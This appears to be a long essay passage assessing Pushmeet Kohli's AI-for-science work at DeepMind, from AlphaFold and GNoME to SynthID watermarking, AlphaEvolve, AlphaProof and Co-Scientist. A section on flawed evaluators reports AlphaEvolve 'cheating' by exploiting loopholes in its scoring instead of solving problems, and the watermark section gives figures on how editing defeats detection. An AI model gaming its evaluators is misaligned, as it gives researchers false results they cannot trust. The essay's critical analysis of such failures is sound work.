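AlphaFold 2 was first used publicly before it was assessed at CASP. In early 2020, researchers had determined the structure of the new coronavirus's spike protein, but not those of several lesser-known proteins. Kohli said on What's Your Problem that the team had predictions for these and wondered whether sharing them was right. Biologists who looked at the predictions urged DeepMind to go ahead, so it published predictions from what he called an "untested model".

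He was a little hard on his own team. In a notice that March, DeepMind reported that the system had predicted the spike protein accurately, though this was a fairly easy test, since structures of the similar spike from the earlier SARS virus were already public. DeepMind also warned that nobody had verified the new predictions by experiment. By the end of the year, laboratories had determined the structure of one of the predicted proteins, ORF3a, and DeepMind reported that its prediction was a close match.

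The decision is consistent with Kohli's 2019 view that the scrutiny a system needs depends on its use. Scientists would test a predicted protein shape many times before it affected a patient, so an error would most likely waste laboratory work. Waiting also had a downside during a pandemic. The biologists' approval supported publishing the predictions but could not show that they were right.

DeepMind consulted more widely before it launched AlphaFold Server, its free online tool, in 2024. Kohli writes that it carried out extensive risk assessments and talked with over fifty experts in biosecurity, research and industry. Outside scientists objected that year when DeepMind published its paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, without the code. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter saying that this made the results hard to check. DeepMind released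 the code for academic use six months after the paper.

### Materials, weather and fusion

Kohli hoped to repeat AlphaFold's success in other fields. DeepMind's *AI for science* (2022) covered DNA, fusion, mathematics and wildlife in the Serengeti, and Google DeepMind's 2024 episode with him covered materials and weather. Bad predictions show up sooner in some of these fields than in others. Weather forecasts can be checked within days, and GraphCast, DeepMind's forecasting model, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Fusion work can also be tested quickly once a reactor is available. In Analytics India Magazine's *Pushmeet Kohli On Solving Intelligence at DeepMind for Humanity & Science*, Kohli said he was "very surprised" that an AI agent could control the superheated plasma in a reactor.

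In November 2023, Kohli said on the podcast *What's Your Problem* that science was "very far" from designing materials rationally. Thirteen days later, DeepMind announced GNoME, a model that searches for stable crystals. In his 2026 essay, Kohli credits it with finding 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of them predicted to be stable enough to be useful, and with the equivalent of 800 years of scientific progress.

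In the GNoME work, a crystal counts as stable if it would not release energy by breaking down into competing compounds. DeepMind checked this with a standard quantum-chemical calculation, which usually assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. A compound can pass this check and still be useless or impossible to make. The figure of eight hundred years implies a rate of 475 stable materials a year, and it counts each prediction as a discovery.

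The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that are impractical for batteries. They also objected to calling the compounds materials before anyone had shown a use for them. DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by its claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The GNoME paper reports that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. This is good evidence that the model can identify crystals that exist, but it doesn't show whether they are useful.

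Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's creators, suggested in Latitude Media's *Can AI revolutionize materials discovery?* (2024) that AI might help more with improving existing materials than with discovering new ones. Kohli writes in his essay that laboratories must make and test the best candidates, and he told Lubroth that DeepMind's planned autonomous materials laboratory was for validation. By that standard, most of GNoME's 2.2 million predicted crystals have yet to be validated.

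Kohli nevertheless told TIME that AI would ultimately solve more problems than it created, by helping people understand the world better. He compared climate change and pandemics to the long scientific argument over whether wine is good for you, "but at the planetary scale". The comparison suits pandemics better than climate change, because scientists already agree on what causes climate change and the harder disputes are over who should cut emissions and who should pay.

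### Marking what AI has made

Convincing fakes are one of the problems AI has created. When Goldstein asked in 2023 what he was working on, Kohli named SynthID, his team's watermark. In images, one neural network makes changes as slight as those in an adversarial example, and another looks for them. According to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, Kohli said the designers made robustness a priority because they assumed people would attack any widely used detector.

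The text version, a project led by Google DeepMind researcher Sumanth Dathathri and Kohli (2024), biases the choice of words instead of adjusting pixels. Suppose a model gives "big" and "large" each a 50% chance of coming next. SynthID uses a secret key and the previous four tokens (words or pieces of words) to give each candidate a 0 or a 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher number, or picks at random if they tie. If "big" has a 1 and "large" has a 0, "big" loses only when both draws are "large", so its chance rises to 75%. In other places the numbers favour "large", so neither word becomes more common overall. The full system repeats this as a knockout tournament with 30 rounds.

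A detector with the key recomputes the numbers and averages them. Ordinary text averages 0.5 and marked text in the one-round example averages 0.625, but chance alone moves the average by about 0.5/√n over n tokens. That is 0.11 for 20 tokens, almost as large as the 0.125 difference between marked and ordinary text, and 0.035 for 200. At 200 tokens, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary passages will catch about 89% of marked ones.

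Editing weakens the signal quickly, because each number depends on five tokens in a row. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the five-token groups remain intact, and the detector in the example catches about 7% of passages. The signal is also weak when a model is almost certain of the next word, as in a short factual answer, because both draws are usually the same.

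In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri and colleagues report testing the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users gave marked and unmarked responses nearly the same share of thumbs up and thumbs down. In Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, Kohli says the watermark does not reduce "the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of generated text. The ratings are good evidence that users didn't notice a difference, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because people may approve of a wrong answer.

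OpenAI has since published figures for a rival text watermark, textGrain. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, its detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. If a teacher checked 1,000 passages and 100 were watermarked, the detector would flag about 80 of those and 9 of the others. If students had edited the watermarked passages that heavily, it would flag about 17 of them and the same 9 others, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the text version of SynthID, which is also the basis of Anthropic's watermark, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). EU law now requires companies to make generated text identifiable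 by machine, but OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls the technology early and significantly limited.

SynthID for images, video and audio is in much wider use. Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, when it opened its detector to everyone (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The detector also recognises content from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Kohli wrote in the announcement that such context helps people make "informed decisions about what to trust".

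A positive result means that one of these companies' tools made or edited the file, without showing which, so a genuine photograph with a retouched sky could test positive. A negative result means less, because the file may come from a company that uses another method, or someone may have removed the mark. A watermark also doesn't show whether content is true, since an AI-generated diagram may be accurate and an unmarked photograph may have a false caption.

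Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) have since extended watermarking to synthetic biology in *SynthID Bio*, aiming to strengthen biosecurity and scientific integrity.

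## From 2023: language models paired with automatic checks

In recent interviews, Kohli argues that a language model that often makes things up can still produce reliable discoveries if a trustworthy evaluator judges its proposals. He calls the evaluator and the search procedure around it the "harness". He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that hallucinations were even welcome in this setting, because a few turned out to be ideas nobody had thought of.

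Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's proposals is a real advance. If the model makes a million proposals, about ten will be advances, and a perfect evaluator will pick out all ten. But if the evaluator wrongly passes one bad proposal in 10,000, about 100 bad ones will get through too, and roughly nine in ten of the "discoveries" will be false. The method can therefore work even when nearly all the model's proposals are wrong, but only if the evaluator passes bad proposals less often than the model makes good ones.

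### Propose, run, score, repeat

FunSearch was the first of these systems from Kohli's unit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid on which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without any three forming a line. Three different points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values add up to a multiple of three. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and at most four can be chosen. In eight dimensions it has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the maximum.

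The search works as follows:

1. A mathematician writes an evaluator, which checks a set for lines and counts its points, and a template program, which builds a set by adding points in order of priority. The template lacks only the function that assigns the priorities.
2. The system shows a language model two earlier versions of that function, ordered by score, and asks for a better one.
3. It runs the new program, and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces a set containing a line.
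4. It scores each remaining program by the size of its set.
5. It stores the program and starts again. It keeps several separate populations of programs, and from time to time restarts the worst half of them from the best programs in the others, so that one mediocre idea cannot take over.

After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line. The previous record was 496. A computer can quickly check the result, so nobody has to trust the language model. The set contains 130,816 pairs of points, and each pair has exactly one third point on its line, so the computer just checks that none of those third points is in the set.

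Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) no longer needs the template. It edits whole programs, in languages that include Python, C++ and the chip-design language Verilog. *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that it needs thousands of attempts, compared with millions for FunSearch. One reason is that its Gemini models are better at coding, so fewer proposals are worthless. In his *Daedalus* essay, Kohli reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on 75% of more than fifty open problems and beat it on 20%. These are good results, but the researchers picked problems that suited the method, so the 20% doesn't show how well it would do on mathematics in general.

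### Forty-eight multiplications

Kohli's favourite example of an indisputable result comes from multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that 49 was the known figure and that AlphaEvolve had reduced it to 48.

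He left out some conditions. Shmuel Winograd had reached 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman 46 in 1970, but their methods assume that xy = yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Their methods therefore don't work on the blocks of a larger matrix, where most of the savings would come from. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks and with complex numbers. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) adapted it to avoid complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*.

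| Method | Multiplications | Arithmetic | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, used twice | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd | 48 | Only where xy = yx | No |
| Waksman | 46 | Only where xy = yx, and halving is possible | No |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Any in which halving is possible | Yes |

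AlphaEvolve's result was therefore an advance on a question that had stood for 56 years, though a narrower one than Kohli's summary suggests. It removes about 2% of the multiplications each time an engineer splits a matrix into sixteen blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be split five times, which leaves (48/49)⁵ of the multiplications, a saving of about 10%. Extra additions may offset some of that.

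### Code that engineers can read

Google constantly has to decide which computer in its data centres should run which job. Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that a neural network might do this well, but that engineers would rather have a piece of code because they would not know how to debug the network if something broke.

AlphaEvolve gave them a very short one. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score that Novikov and colleagues published is

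score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each resource on machine A, A scores −3. If it would take 80% of the free processing power on machine B and 20% of the free memory, B scores −5.25. The job goes to A, which makes sense, because B would be left with plenty of memory and hardly any processing power to use it with. An engineer can see this from the formula, and can also see that it needs a special rule for a job that uses no memory, since c/m would then divide by zero.

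Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Kohli suggested that making code readable might slightly reduce its performance, but Novikov and colleagues found that this code did better than a neural network trained by trial and error.

Readable code also helped with the cap set work. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the FunSearch team, noticed symmetries in one of the programs, and the team used them to narrow a later search. But a person can read every line of a program without seeing why it works. Kohli writes in his essay that AlphaEvolve "does not operate as a black box", yet he told Lubroth that some of the algorithms it discovers are "very difficult to figure out currently" and need more work on interpretability. The second statement is more careful, particularly for programs hundreds of lines long.

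### Exploiting a flawed evaluator

When Sequoia's hosts asked where AlphaEvolve would be most useful, Kohli said it would be wherever someone can say, "I really trust this evaluation scheme." That condition is demanding because the search keeps any program that scores well, even if the score is mistaken.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran into this when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Their *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One loophole appeared when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points. Another came from using cheap language models as judges.

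In a simple case of the first kind, a function must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, even though it equals −1 halfway between each neighbouring pair. A person would be unlikely to submit this function by accident, but a search that tries thousands of candidates and rewards the lowest values will tend towards something like it. If the evaluator checks more points, the search can still find functions with narrower dips between them. The interval method that Kohli's group used on neural networks is a better fix because it leaves no gaps between points.

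An evaluator can also work perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Kohli writes that scientists who use the newer agents face a "specification problem" because the agents tend to find solutions that break unstated assumptions unless the scientists describe the problem extremely precisely. This is the same difficulty as the partial specifications he discussed in 2019. A stronger search makes it worse because it finds more of the solutions that the scientist didn't think to exclude.

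In most of science, the evaluator is a simulation or a rough measurement, so its results still need validation, as Kohli accepts. He gives drug development as an example of how slow validation can be. He told Sequoia's hosts that AlphaFold helped cut one stage from as much as two years to weeks or months, but a drug must still go through toxicity tests and three phases of clinical trials. People can also act as evaluators, though his team had not tried this with AlphaEvolve, and few people could carefully judge thousands of proposals.

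### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has an evaluator that is much less likely to accept a wrong answer. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. AlphaProof, another system from Kohli's unit, learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean and training on the proofs that passed. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

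With an evaluator this good, a low success rate does little harm. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a successor solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from mathematician Paul Erdős's list, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Two of the Erdős problems it solved had been open for 56 years. It failed on more than 90% of each set, but those failures used only computing time.

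OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is a bigger test, and not all of it had such a check. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. If the three withdrawn papers had no code, they support Kohli's argument, because the errors got through where the evaluator was missing. If they did have code, the mistake must have been in the formal statement or in a part of the paper the code did not cover, which would be a warning about how much a Lean proof guarantees. The 45%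 figure doesn't show whether these three papers had code, so the withdrawals can't yet count as evidence for either explanation.

Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. This may take an afternoon for a famous theorem, but it can be most of the work for a piece of software.

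Kohli's unit has since applied the same approach to security. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had written over three million lines of Lean proof about the core cryptographic protections in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The proofs go down to the machine instructions that a processor runs, so they would also catch errors that a compiler introduces when it translates correct source code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and notes that the proofs cover a small program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, rather than the whole of Signal's code library.

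This is a different task from proving that a neural network is reliable. Signal is ordinary software with fairly precise security requirements. The language model only writes the proof, and Lean rejects the proof if it is invalid.

### Models as judges

AI Co-Scientist, which Google launched in 2025, works on questions that have no such evaluator. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and copies of Gemini with different instructions propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and rewrite the best. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes the system as a coalition of specialised agents.

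Gottweis and colleagues (2025) explain the ranking in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Hypotheses meet in pairs, a model judges which is better, and each gains or loses points under the Elo system that chess players use. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means about a 76% chance. Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that the system's first answer may be little better than Gemini's own, but that its answers improve over days of computation. He suspects that Gemini is better at judging ideas than at having them, and compares this to problems in computer science whose solutions are easy to check and hard to find.

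The comparison with sudoku makes Co-Scientist's judging seem more reliable than it is. A completed sudoku is easy to check against the rules, but finding out whether a biological hypothesis is true takes an experiment. Elo ratings are also purely relative, and one hypothesis will win the tournament even if all of them are false. Gottweis and colleagues did find that higher ratings went with more correct answers on a set of hard science questions, so the ratings are somewhat informative. But the same model proposes and judges the hypotheses, and an error that leads it to propose a false hypothesis may also lead it to rate that hypothesis highly. Kohli counted it as an advantage of mathematics that nobody there needs to rely on a language model's score.

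The best-known evidence for Co-Scientist concerns bacteria. Lubroth told Kohli that the system had taken 48 hours to rediscover an unpublished mechanism that a laboratory had spent more than ten years working out. That laboratory, José Penadés's at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like shells. A shell needs a tail to get into a cell, and a given tail fits only certain species. These pieces of DNA make their own shells but no tails, yet nearly identical copies turn up in very different bacteria. Penadés's group had found, but not yet published, that this happens because the shells pick up tails from many different viruses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first.

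New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?* (2025) then pointed out that the group had published a large part of the answer in 2023, in a paper whose title states that these elements steal tails from viruses, and that the system had received this paper. Penadés agreed that the pieces were already in print, though scattered. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from the viruses of other species. This step was useful and had taken his group a long time, but it was much smaller than the whole discovery. The ten years also included choosing the question and doing the experiments, while the 48 hours covered only proposing an answer. Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis at once because he already had the laboratory results. A scientist without them would have had to test it, and perhaps competing hypotheses too.

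### The "what" and the "how"

Kohli did not dispute the 48-hour figure when Lubroth raised it, and his conclusion fits the more modest reading. As AI gets faster at solving problems, he said, progress will depend on how quickly people can specify a problem and validate the result. He divides science into the "what" (choosing and defining a problem) and the "how" (solving it). He expects AI to gradually take over the "how" but people to keep the "what" for the foreseeable future, because an AI could pick the best problem for humanity only if it had a model of society as a whole.

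His four conditions for choosing a problem are part of the "what", as is deciding how to measure progress. He said his unit starts so few projects because working out how to measure progress takes so much work. AlphaFold had CASP and the Protein Data Bank. Researchers who want to simulate a whole cell have nothing comparable, because cells vary much more than proteins do and the existing data are noisy.

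Kohli also traced this way of working back to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Google DeepMind's *10 Years of AlphaGo*, his March 2026 podcast episode, presents that match as the foundation for the later work on algorithms and proteins. He explained the technical link to Lubroth in May. AlphaGo found its famous 37th move in the second game, which human players almost never made, by combining a network that suggested moves with a search that tested them. Go suits this method unusually well, however, because the rules decide who has won.

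The *Nature* finding that Kohli attributed to correlation comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), which analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Kohli's explanation was that fields with plenty of data take up AI first. He said that in the long run AI is "a tide that will lift all boats."

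The objection about correlation is a good one against the first set of figures, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, but it is weaker against the narrowing. Lubroth had already suggested that AI draws research towards areas rich in data, and Kohli's reply largely describes the same process but predicts that it will end. The study also found the narrowing within each of the six disciplines it examined, so the early start of a few data-rich disciplines can't be the whole explanation. Kohli's own methods also favour a narrower range of problems, because AlphaEvolve can only work on those that have an evaluator. Other fields may well catch up as they collect data, but he offered no evidence that they were doing so.

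Google is making these tools available to more people. Its notice for Kohli's *Release Notes* interview in 2025 said that Co-Scientist and similar tools aim to make breakthroughs like AlphaFold possible for everyone, and a research tool it announced in 2026 uses AlphaEvolve to generate and score thousands of programs. Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that the two main bottlenecks were access and validation. Wider access will make validation harder, because many of the new users will write their own evaluators without an expert like Terence Tao to notice when the system is cheating. Kohli seems aware of the danger. He writes in his essay that if people come to depend on systems they don't fully understand, "we risk accepting their answers without sufficient scrutiny."
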